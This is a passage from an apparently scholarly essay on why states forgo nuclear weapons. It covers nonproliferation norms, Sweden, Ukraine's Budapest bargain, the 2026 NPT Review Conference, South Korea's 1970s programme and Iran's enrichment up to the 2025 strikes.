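Maria Rost Rublee (2009) gives norms a larger role in such decisions. In *Nonproliferation Norms*, she studied Sweden, Japan, Egypt, Libya and Germany, and distinguished three ways social pressure can keep a state from building the bomb. In persuasion, leaders stop wanting the bomb. In social conformity, they still want it but expect approval for going without it or disgrace for having it. In identification, they follow the example of a country or group that matters to them.

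Persuasion fits Erlander best. He began to doubt the bomb in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that it would make Sweden more vulnerable and the world less safe. He had changed his mind, but partly for the sake of Swedish security. RAND's *Sweden Without the Bomb* draws a similar lesson from the defence specialists who studied the question, and suggests that the best barrier to proliferation may be to make states like Sweden better nuclear strategists. The military and the Conservatives are harder to fit into Rublee's scheme. They gave up a weapon that had become awkward to pay for and that they thought American protection had made less necessary.

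Jonter has not always given norms the same weight. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) listed stronger international norms among the reasons Sweden gave up the option, along with public opposition, American policy and the conflict between civilian and military aims. His 2019 list kept the other three reasons but dropped norms, and he added that Sweden would hardly have changed course without Erlander's skilful management.

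The order of events gives some support to both scholars. Domestic opposition had blocked an open weapons programme by 1958, before American fuel disrupted the plans for Marviken and eight years before Sweden abandoned the preparations. But there was no treaty then, and the international norm was weak. A moral and political campaign at home stopped Erlander by threatening to split his party. The international norm mattered more as an argument for waiting, since Sweden could hardly urge others to disarm while it was building a bomb.

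Production difficulty meant that a Swedish bomb would take years, and cost estimates do not capture the political effect of that delay. If Sweden could have had a bomb in a year, supporters might have won in 1955, when few people had thought about the question. Because it would take much longer, Erlander could postpone the decision with little military disadvantage, and public opinion had time to turn. Jonter similarly writes that a slow programme in an open democracy gives opponents time to organise.

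Some people's jobs then came to depend on Sweden's new policy. From 1962 the diplomat Alva Myrdal led Sweden's work at the disarmament talks in Geneva, for which she later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. FOA's weapon researchers advised her delegation, and by the 1970s many of them worked on disarmament. Rublee describes something similar in Japan and Egypt, where commitments to the treaty "grew legs" in the form of offices and budgets (quoted in Potter, 2010, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*). A later government that wanted the bomb would first have had to dismantle all this.

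### How the norm grew

In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, including that of the United States. Abolition failed, and for the next fifteen years most governments assumed that a state could arm itself with whatever others had. Sweden's parties could debate the bomb openly in 1955 because no international rule prohibited such weapons.

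A separate norm, usually called the nuclear taboo, was forming against using the weapons. No state has exploded one in war since Nagasaki. Some American leaders resented the taboo at first. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would have to destroy it, but the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, or later in Vietnam. The taboo can discourage proliferation by making the bomb less useful. Swedlund wanted a weapon to use against an invading army, and such a weapon is much less useful to a government that would never order the attack. But the taboo does not forbid owning a bomb for deterrence, so a state can respect it and still reject the norm against having nuclear weapons.

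The norm against acquiring the bomb took shape in 1961. That December the General Assembly adopted a Swedish resolution. According to Bergenäs, it asked the Secretary-General to find out under what conditions states without nuclear weapons would agree to stay without them. The Assembly then unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty to stop the weapons from spreading. Sweden helped create the norm before fully accepting it, since it was still keeping its own nuclear option open.

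Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose study Potter summarises, see the Irish resolution as a turning point. They found that the share of the world's states engaged in nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They argue that countries that became independent later accepted from the start that a respectable state has no bomb, while older states had to unlearn the opposite idea. But the share fell partly because dozens of former colonies joined the count in those years, and most of them could not have built a bomb anyway. The decisions of older states to stop are better evidence of the norm's effect, but Müller and Schmidt admit that it influenced those states less.

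Regional treaties spread the norm further. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and states in the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia later did the same. These nuclear-weapon-free zones now cover the southern hemisphere. The Central Asian zone includes Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons.

The NPT became nearly universal only gradually. South Africa joined in 1991, and France and China in 1992, so refusing to join was much more unusual when Ukraine had to decide what to do with its arsenal than when Sweden signed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The only UN members now outside it are India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

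### What Ukraine inherited

The Soviet Union left roughly 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, on long-range missiles and bombers. It also left a larger number of short-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine had physical custody of the strategic weapons, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukrainian engineers had built some of those missiles and could probably have bypassed the launch controls eventually. Keeping the arsenal working would have been harder, because warheads need regular maintenance and Ukraine had no plant to make them, enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. It would have needed such plants to replace the inherited warheads when they wore out.

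In its 1990 declaration of sovereignty, Ukraine promised not to accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Memories of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the wish to be free of Moscow both encouraged that promise. After independence, Ukrainian politicians began to ask why they should hand valuable weapons to Russia, a country some of them already feared. In 1993 parliament claimed ownership of the warheads but not the right to launch them.

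In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would give up the warheads and that Russia would compensate it for the uranium in them by supplying fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantling. In December, after Ukraine had agreed to join the NPT, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. According to *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022), they promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They did not promise to defend it. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the last warheads had gone to Russia by 1996.

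The historian Mariana Budjeryn argues that the NPT influenced this bargain more than its critics allow. The treaty recognises only two kinds of state, those that tested a weapon before 1967 and those that have none, so Ukraine could not join as a state that owned warheads but did not control them. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* summarises her book, *Inheriting the Bomb*, as saying that Ukraine failed to change the terms because the NPT was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge under diplomatic pressure. Ukraine wanted other countries to accept it as a normal state, which by then meant being in the treaty.

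Potter also studied the decision and ranks the NPT second to economics as a reason for it. Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse and a breakaway Crimea more than a foreign attack, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. American officials also kept reminding them that access to foreign money and technology depended on giving up the arsenal. Potter found different motives in Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had also inherited Soviet weapons. Kazakhstan's leaders were in no hurry to disarm and saw the weapons as something to bargain with. Stanislav Shushkevich, who led Belarus and was a nuclear physicist by training, thought nuclear weapons immoral and unnecessary.

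Potter explains why Ukraine needed a deal, and Budjeryn explains why the deal had to leave it with no nuclear weapons. Even without a treaty, the United States would have wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, because it did not want more nuclear-armed states. But it would have found it harder to win other governments' support if it had been asking for a favour rather than for compliance with a rule that nearly all of them had accepted. Ukraine yielded because it was weak, but the norm probably made the pressure on it broader and more consistent, and it ruled out the halfway positions that Ukraine tried to take.

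### After the invasions

Russia broke its Budapest promises when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again on a far larger scale in 2022. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2022), Budjeryn recalled that Ukraine had asked for a meeting under the memorandum, and that Russia's foreign minister, who was in Paris at the time, did not attend. Russia argued that it had made the promises to a different Ukrainian government. She rejects this because states make agreements with countries, not with whoever governs them.

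Budjeryn says that Ukraine made the right decision at the time when it gave up its nuclear weapons. Many people now think it should have kept them, and Budjeryn understands the regret but says that some of it is poorly informed. Ukraine would have had to pay for the arsenal during an economic collapse, probably without Western aid, and to secure control of the weapons while Russia watched. Keeping them in 1994 would therefore not simply have given today's Ukraine a working deterrent.

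For a state with no nuclear weapons, the more useful lesson may be about security promises. The Budapest Memorandum was easy to sign because it obliged nobody to fight. After 2022 Finland and Sweden gave up military non-alignment and joined NATO, whose members do promise to defend one another. In *Sweden's Slippery Slope*, Lind (2026), who directs the Swedish branch of a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, complains that her country has since embraced nuclear deterrence. Sweden relies on its allies' weapons for this and has not restarted its own programme. Wennstrom notes that Sweden could legally leave the NPT but still has no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

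No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2014, but that offers little reassurance, because a programme started in 2022 might not have produced anything yet and governments that doubt the treaty have good reasons to keep quiet. The war also showed that a nuclear-armed state could invade its neighbour and use nuclear threats to discourage others from intervening. A study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) compares the nuclear norms to dominoes and warns that any use of the weapons could call the whole order into question. Budjeryn is more measured in Pankieiev's *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*, saying that international rules still matter but that nobody should count on them to stop a powerful state determined to break them.

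### Is the norm only for states that can afford it?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, doubt that the norm has had much effect, because most NPT members gave up little by following it. According to Potter, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found that states joined the treaty quickly if they faced little danger or would have struggled to build a bomb, while those with more to lose held back. Jacques Hymans argues that the treaty looks successful because few leaders have wanted nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mostly chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified the treaty, while Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea pursued weapons after joining.

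The objection is convincing for most members, and it partly fits Sweden too, since the bomb had lost much of its appeal before Sweden signed. But it treats what a state gives up by following a norm as fixed, when norms can change that. In 1955 a Swedish bomb was a defence project with a price. Ten years later it also threatened the unity of the governing party and Sweden's standing in Geneva. Sagan similarly thinks the NPT strengthens opponents of the bomb inside a government. They can warn that building one would break a promise, and its supporters have to explain why that would be worth it.

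Ukraine supports the reply less well. Other governments used aid and isolation, as well as disapproval, to make giving up the weapons more attractive than keeping them. Those governments may have cared more because a treaty existed, but they could also make exceptions when it suited them, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India in 2008. The United States pressed both Sweden and Ukraine, so neither case isolates the effect of the norm. The two cases are consistent with a norm that makes restraint easier to choose and harder to reverse, but they do not show that the norm alone can restrain a determined government.

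### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how well they are keeping it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

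This time the dispute was mainly about Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the last draft included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." American diplomats insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

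He had already cut it from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement. The five nuclear-armed members disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of expanding arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both this resistance and the Iran war.

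Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty remains in force whatever a conference decides. No member claimed a right to build the bomb, and Iran's delegate denied that his country had been close to one. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still strongly support the treaty in words but do little to carry it out. North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty and tested a bomb, but the final draft, a compromise that was never adopted, did not mention it. A paragraph on North Korea had been removed, apparently because Russia objected. The next review is due in 2031.

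## South Korea: a programme stopped by its ally

In the early 1970s South Korea secretly set out to build nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised to defend it and kept tens of thousands of troops there. American officials found out in 1974, and by early 1976 they had persuaded South Korea to give up the plant it needed to extract plutonium. The United States also pressed Sweden and Ukraine, but South Korea relied on it for defence. The case therefore helps in judging how much security guarantees explain the limited spread of nuclear weapons, and what might happen as allies come to doubt them.

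### A partial withdrawal

President Park Chung-hee, a general who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979, began to doubt American protection after the United States reacted, in his view, too cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. Early in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. The historian Se Young Jang, cited in Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017), calls this decision a major catalyst for Park's secret weapons programme, the 890 Project. Park's papers may not have survived, so historians infer his motives from interviews with former officials and from American documents.

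The United States still promised to defend South Korea and still kept nuclear weapons there, as it had since 1958. But it had withdrawn a third of its troops there over Park's objections, and he feared that it would abandon South Korea if its wider strategy required this.

South Korea had little of what it needed to make plutonium, so it planned to buy the rest in two stages. According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020), it would first buy heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor from Canada, which were better suited to making weapon-grade plutonium than the light-water reactors the United States sold. It would then buy reprocessing technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. Pakistan had a similar plan at the time, and both countries could present the purchases as civilian.

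### How Washington found out

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. Its evidence was little more than a newspaper editorial and conversations with diplomats. Better evidence came that autumn from South Korea's attempts to buy equipment. American intelligence learned that South Korea was negotiating with France, and a French diplomat confirmed this to the head of the US arms control agency during the talks that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The talks were therefore a useful source of information a year before the suppliers agreed on any rules.

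Park had also told Korean journalists that he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, according to a report prepared for Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State. American analysts thought this timetable much too optimistic. One early estimate was that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated safeguards, and a study in January 1975 concluded that it could have weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

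South Korea ratified the NPT in the spring of 1975, largely because Canada insisted on it before selling a power reactor. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that the government did not regard this as the end of its military programme, and it went on negotiating with France. In June Park told the Washington Post that if South Korea lost the American "nuclear umbrella", "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". The umbrella, which specialists call extended deterrence, is an ally's promise to use its own nuclear weapons if necessary to defend another state. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes how much Park's remark alarmed the White House.

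### Two refusals

American officials took several months to agree on a response. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* outlined for Kissinger the staff's proposed warning to the South Koreans that they could lose American nuclear help over the French plant, above all a pending government-backed loan for their second American reactor, Kori II. Burr quotes the two advisers' objection that even if the United States stopped the sale, "the basic incentives for ROK [Republic of Korea] nuclear weapons development will remain." They also thought South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not give.

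Kissinger approved the approach anyway, and the ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Koreans to cancel the plant. On 8 September the acting foreign minister refused. He said that the plant was only for study, that cancelling would destroy South Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing without even having joined the NPT. Sneider answered that Japan did not border North Korea. Japan was buying a much larger French plant, and the comparison with Japan angered South Korean officials throughout the talks.

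In October Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, told the South Korean ambassador that the supposedly small plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran continuously for a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and admitted that South Korea might have to cancel, but his government then refused a second time.

An American official in Seoul was reluctant to force a confrontation with Park, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive. He thought the South Koreans were a long way from a bomb and that the United States could monitor the plant. But Kissinger's advisers in Washington suspected that Park was partly bluffing, and they worried that he might also buy reactors from France, which would make the threat to the American loan much less effective. On 2 December Kissinger chose to increase the pressure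 and, if necessary, to take the matter to Park himself.

By then the United States had secured the support of the other two suppliers. The table below combines the accounts of Burr, Gheorghe, and Choi and Lee.

| Government | Threats | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | withhold money for reactors it had already sold, and end all nuclear trade | keep its troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea; support talks on a regional reprocessing plant |
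| Canada | refuse to supply its power reactor | supply the reactor if South Korea dropped the French plant |
| France | none | accept cancellation if Saint-Gobain received compensation |

In January 1976 South Korea agreed to give up the plant. The Wilson Center dates the formal suspension of the weapons programme to that December, though some interest remained. Gheorghe writes that South Korean scientists experimented with enriching uranium but soon realised that their facility could not produce enough for a bomb. Chun Doo-hwan, who became president in 1980, had ended the effort by 1981.

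### What the suppliers did and what the alliance did

The suppliers stopped South Korea from getting plutonium. Without the French reprocessing plant, it went years with no practical way to extract any. Canada was reluctant to sell the research reactor, and the United States had secured a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in the reactors it supplied, so even a finished plant would have had less spent fuel to reprocess.

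But the suppliers acted largely because the United States organised them. A French official told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not mind if South Korea cancelled, but he did not offer to break the contract. American diplomacy with two friendly governments did more than the suppliers' new guidelines, which the group adopted in the same month that South Korea gave way. Gheorghe, however, treats the case as a success for the suppliers' cartel.

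Refusing to sell Park the plant would probably not have stopped him if he had remained determined. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan two years later, and Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuges instead. South Korea's industry was growing fast, and by Kemp's account of the centrifuge, a small team of engineers could have developed a basic machine within a few years. Park could also have waited for another seller.

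American pressure alone would not have been enough either. The threat to the Kori II loan had already failed twice in the autumn of 1975, when the French contract was still in force. If France had delivered the plant quickly and offered reactors on good terms, Park would have had both a source of plutonium and less need for American loans. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* likewise reports, based on the declassified documents, that the American effort required both strong pressure on South Korea and help from Canada and France.

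Choi and Lee argue, however, that Park was partly bargaining. Before January 1976 his government had signalled that it was willing to stop, but it delayed a formal decision while it discussed what the United States would offer in return. Bargaining would explain why he talked about his secret bomb project to an American newspaper. It doesn't explain why he had hidden the project for several years, since a bargaining chip is useful only if the other side knows about it. Park may well have wanted a bomb at first and settled for a firmer guarantee once he saw how hard the bomb would be to get.

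### How a guarantee restrains an ally

An ally's guarantee makes a state's own nuclear weapon less useful, because the ally's arsenal already deters some of the attacks the weapon would deter. Dependence on the ally also gives the state more to lose by building one, since the ally can withdraw its troops or cut off arms, loans or trade. Choi and Lee cite Etel Solingen's argument that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan relied on access to a world market led by the United States and could not risk losing it for a bomb, while North Korea had much less trade to lose.

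Both effects weaken when the ally pulls back. A national weapon becomes more valuable, and the ally has less left to withhold. This also limits what the ally can threaten. Withdrawing US troops to punish South Korea in 1975 would have given Park his best reason yet to build a bomb. The threats in the table concern reactors and money, and troops appear only among the offers.

ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* calls extended deterrence "our best non-proliferation tool" and says it is the main reason Kennedy's forecast failed. McNamara's 1963 list of eight likely nuclear states gives this some support. Three of them, West Germany, Japan and Australia, were American allies, and none built a weapon. Of the other five, all but Sweden did. But eight countries are too few to prove much, and the allies differed from the rest in other ways. West Germany and Japan had lost a world war and faced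 legal and political limits that China and India did not. Extended deterrence also cannot explain why dozens of states with no nuclear-armed protector never tried to build a weapon.

Britain and France are harder to explain, because they built the bomb despite being American allies. Britain decided to build it in 1947, two years before the North Atlantic Treaty, when the United States had just cut off nuclear cooperation and had not yet promised to defend anyone in Europe. But France had belonged to NATO for more than ten years when it tested its first weapon in 1960.

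South Korea is better evidence than France that allies start nuclear programmes because they doubt their guarantee, since Park objected to the troop withdrawal before he started his programme. Doubt is also the usual explanation for France. Panda (2025), in *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation*, recalls that President de Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States "would be ready to trade New York for Paris". The question was reasonable, since defending France could have brought a Soviet attack on American cities. But de Gaulle asked it a year after the French test, so it is poor evidence of why France had started, and the CIA's analysts thought that France mainly wanted prestige. Inferring doubt from the fact that an ally built a bomb would be circular, because no ally could then count against the theory.

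South Korea's dependence on foreign technology and loans explains more of the difference from France. South Korea needed them for almost every step, while France built and paid for its own reactors and plutonium plants, so the United States had little to withhold from it. Some of the difference may also be due to the norm, because South Korea had joined the NPT by the time it gave way, while France tested its weapon before the treaty existed.

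American governments have not always used their leverage over allies. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* notes that the United States tacitly accepted Israel's secret arsenal to protect a key partnership, and agreed to share sensitive technology with West Germany rather than alienate it. Dependence on the United States restrains an ally only if the ally expects the United States to object.

### Doubts about the umbrella in 2026

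South Korea now faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, which Park did not. In a Foreign Affairs article summarised in Glavcom's *Ядерна парасолька США дала тріщину*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press estimate that the North has 50 to 90 warheads and expect it to be able to threaten American cities soon. South Korea would then have reason to ask, as de Gaulle did for France, whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend an ally.

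The United States has become vaguer about what it promises. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence. The Pentagon wrote that allies would "take primary responsibility" for their own defence, with "critical but more limited U.S. support". Chomsky writes in *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions* that the government had argued for strengthening extended deterrence in its nuclear reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022, and had linked it to nonproliferation each time.

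The Cipher Brief's *The nuclear umbrella is bent not broken* points out that, despite this omission, the Pentagon did not renounce the umbrella, and that it asked Europe to take the lead only in its conventional defence. The Pentagon also wants tactical nuclear weapons to play a larger role in defending allies, according to Bahk's *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula* (2026). The United States removed its last such weapons from South Korea in 1991.

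The more public signal came on 16 August 2026, when President Trump ordered cuts to the annual military exercises with South Korea. He described North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful" (Sohn and Lee, 2026, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*). According to Interia's *Trump wywoła nuklearny chaos w Azji?*, the exercises were to end a week early and leave out the practice response to a North Korean attack. This is a smaller step than the withdrawal of 1970, and about 28,000 American troops remain in South Korea. But Park started his programme while more than 40,000 were still there.

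Interia also reports that public support for a national nuclear weapon reached a record 80 per cent in the 2026 survey by the Asan Institute in Seoul. In Sweden, support stood at 40 per cent in 1957, before the campaign against the bomb turned the public against it. The nonproliferation norm has little influence on the South Korean public, even though the country has belonged to the NPT for half a century, so public disapproval cannot be what restrains the government. But unlike survey respondents, South Korea's leaders have to weigh sanctions and the loss of an ally. An analyst quoted in GPS Daily's *Trump prompts US allies to reopen nuclear weapons debate* thinks that South Korea could not build a bomb without at least tacit American approval.

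Some Americans might now give that approval. Lind and Press suggest either that the allies share control of American weapons, as NATO does, or that South Korea leave the NPT and build its own, with the United States protecting it in the meantime. The second option would reverse the policy of 1975. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) traces the idea of accepting nuclear weapons in friendly states to mid-twentieth-century debates and considers what it would mean for America's traditional role as gatekeeper of the nonproliferation system.

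### Which barriers would remain

In a CNBC report of August 2026, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *Nukes all around?*, analysts warn that the fading US security guarantee could set off a cascade of new nuclear states. The report also says that no ally has decided to build a bomb. If the guarantee keeps weakening and the allies still abstain, something else must be restraining them, and what that is probably differs by country.

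Poland would mostly be a test of the production barrier. Lind and Press consider a Polish bomb unrealistic in the near term because the country has neither suitable submarines nor enough nuclear fuel to build an arsenal quickly. They find that Poland and the Baltic states are more interested in a share of the allied nuclear force. France offers a partial substitute for the American umbrella, and nine countries have joined the "forward deterrence" partnership that President Macron announced in March. If Poland remains without a bomb, that will be little evidence of the norm's effect.

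Japan is a better test of the norm, because it can already enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so it would not need a foreign supplier for the hardest step. Tayal's *How Dependable Are US Security Guarantees For Japan, S. Korea?* gives an estimate of three to five years for Japan to build a working arsenal. For decades Japan has followed three principles against possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them on its territory. In late 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was reluctant to rule out revising them. A revision would not necessarily mean that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons had failed, because Japan could drop the third principle and allow in American weapons without acquiring its own.

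South Korea lies between the two. Lind and Press say it already has the submarines, aircraft and mobile missile launchers it would need, and lacks only the warheads. But warheads need fissile material, and South Korea still has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its agreement with the United States, revised in 2015, does not allow it to enrich uranium or reprocess its used fuel, while Japan may do both. South Korean officials complained about the same difference in 1975.

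This may change, as Trump and President Lee Jae-myung agreed at a summit in August 2025 to discuss reprocessing, and CNBC reports that the two governments opened talks in the summer of 2026 on peaceful enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea has civilian reasons to want both, since its storage for used fuel is nearly full, but the plants could also produce material for weapons. If the United States agreed to them while reducing its military commitment, it would loosen both restraints that stopped Park. It would also lose its best source of warning, since American officials discovered Park's programme mainly because he had to buy the reprocessing plant abroad. A country with its own plants could begin without buying anything, and the IAEA's inspectors would then be the most likely people to notice.

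## Iran: delay by controls, sanctions and force

By June 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten nuclear weapons but had not built one. Over the previous four decades other governments had refused to sell it equipment, imposed sanctions, sabotaged its plants and negotiated limits on its work. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they went to war with it. Since Iran faced nearly every barrier in turn, we can compare how long each one delayed its nuclear program. It is harder to say whether Iran would have built a bomb without these barriers.

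### A secret option

Iran joined the NPT under the Shah, before the 1979 revolution overthrew him. Iraq invaded the next year and used chemical weapons in the war, which lasted until 1988. The United States, the Soviet Union, France and Britain helped Iraq. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, writes that Iran's leaders secretly began work on enrichment at that time so that they could make a nuclear weapon if anyone threatened Iran on that scale again.

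In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from A. Q. Khan's network, and in the mid-1990s it bought more drawings, along with parts for about 500 centrifuges. It first enriched uranium in a working cascade, a group of connected centrifuges, in 2006, nineteen years after the first purchase. Pakistan took about eleven years to get from Khan's stolen plans to a bomb. Export controls caused some of Iran's delay, because it had to buy parts secretly through middlemen. But Khan's design was also hard to build, and Iran was recovering from a ruinous war, so nobody can say how much of the delay the controls caused.

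In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited it in February 2003, a month before the United States invaded Iraq. That autumn Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and the suspension lasted, with interruptions, until January 2006.

Iran also stopped work on the weapon itself. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and former Iranian nuclear negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian write that the IAEA concluded in 2011 that Iran had run a weapons programme before 2003. They also cite official American assessments that Iran halted the programme in late 2003 and has not resumed it. This pause has lasted longer than any other delay in Iran's case, although it was Iran's own decision.

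### Sanctions and sabotage

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Between December 2006 and June 2010, the Council passed four rounds of sanctions, which banned sales of enrichment equipment and froze the assets of people and companies in Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and the European Union later cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system and oil market.

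American intelligence analysts judged in November 2007 that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By early 2015, American officials thought Iran could do so within two to three months if it chose to. The later sanctions therefore did not delay Iran beyond the forecast period. They did affect the quality of its centrifuges, because Iran had trouble buying the special steel and carbon fibre that better models need and relied mainly on its oldest model. They also gave Iran a strong economic reason to negotiate.

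Sabotage overlapped with the sanctions. A cyberattack in about 2009 and 2010 wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the next two years. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the cyberattack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran's output of enriched uranium had soon recovered. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because Iranian engineers still knew how to build the centrifuges.

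### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, and to stockpile no more than about 203 kilograms of it over the same period. It agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, for ten years. It also agreed to rebuild a heavy-water reactor so that it would produce little plutonium, and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. In return the other governments lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. According to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*, Iran sent 97 per cent of its enriched uranium to Russia.

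The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are, and how far it has already enriched its stock. It excludes the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon, which would probably take months more. The estimates below come from American officials.

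| Date | Iran's highest current enrichment | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| early 2015, before the agreement | 5% | two to three months |
| 2016–18, under the agreement | 3.67% | about a year |
| February 2023 | 60% | about 12 days |
| May 2025 | 60% | probably less than a week |

The agreement added nine or ten months of warning, which would have given other governments time to respond if Iran had started making weapon-grade material. The extra warning lasted only while both sides kept to the agreement. Iran had put its surplus centrifuges in storage, and the main limits were due to expire between 2025 and 2031.

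President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions to force Iran into a better deal. Critics of the agreement had complained that it was temporary, and Perkovich adds that it did not deal with Iran's support for armed groups or the other reasons Israel and the Gulf states feared Iran. But Kimball (2026), in *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy*, writes that the agreement had been "effectively blocking Iran's path to a bomb". The breakout estimates support him for the years when Iran complied.

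### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

Iran stayed in the agreement for a year after the United States left. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran began dropping its commitments on 8 May 2019 and had abandoned all of them by 23 February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it kept them.

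Sabotage contributed to this. In November 2020 assassins killed the scientist who had led the old weapons programme. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and fewer inspections, which led to the February cut-off. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent, and its president presented the decision as an answer to the attack. Iran might have taken these steps anyway to gain leverage over sanctions, but any delay from the damage must still be weighed against the faster enrichment and weaker monitoring that followed.

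The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost fifty times the limit in the agreement. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60 per cent, a level no other NPT member without nuclear weapons had reached. This material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if each takes 25 kilograms.

Iran had already done most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb by the time it reached 60 per cent. Von Hippel and Mousavian calculate that a single cascade of 175 of Iran's most advanced centrifuges could turn this stock into material for one bomb every 25 days, and into material for all ten bombs in about eight months. Such a cascade would have used less than 1 per cent of the more than 20,000 centrifuges Iran had installed.

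### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, before the visit. On 22 June the United States bombed the deeply buried plant at Fordow as well as Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later.

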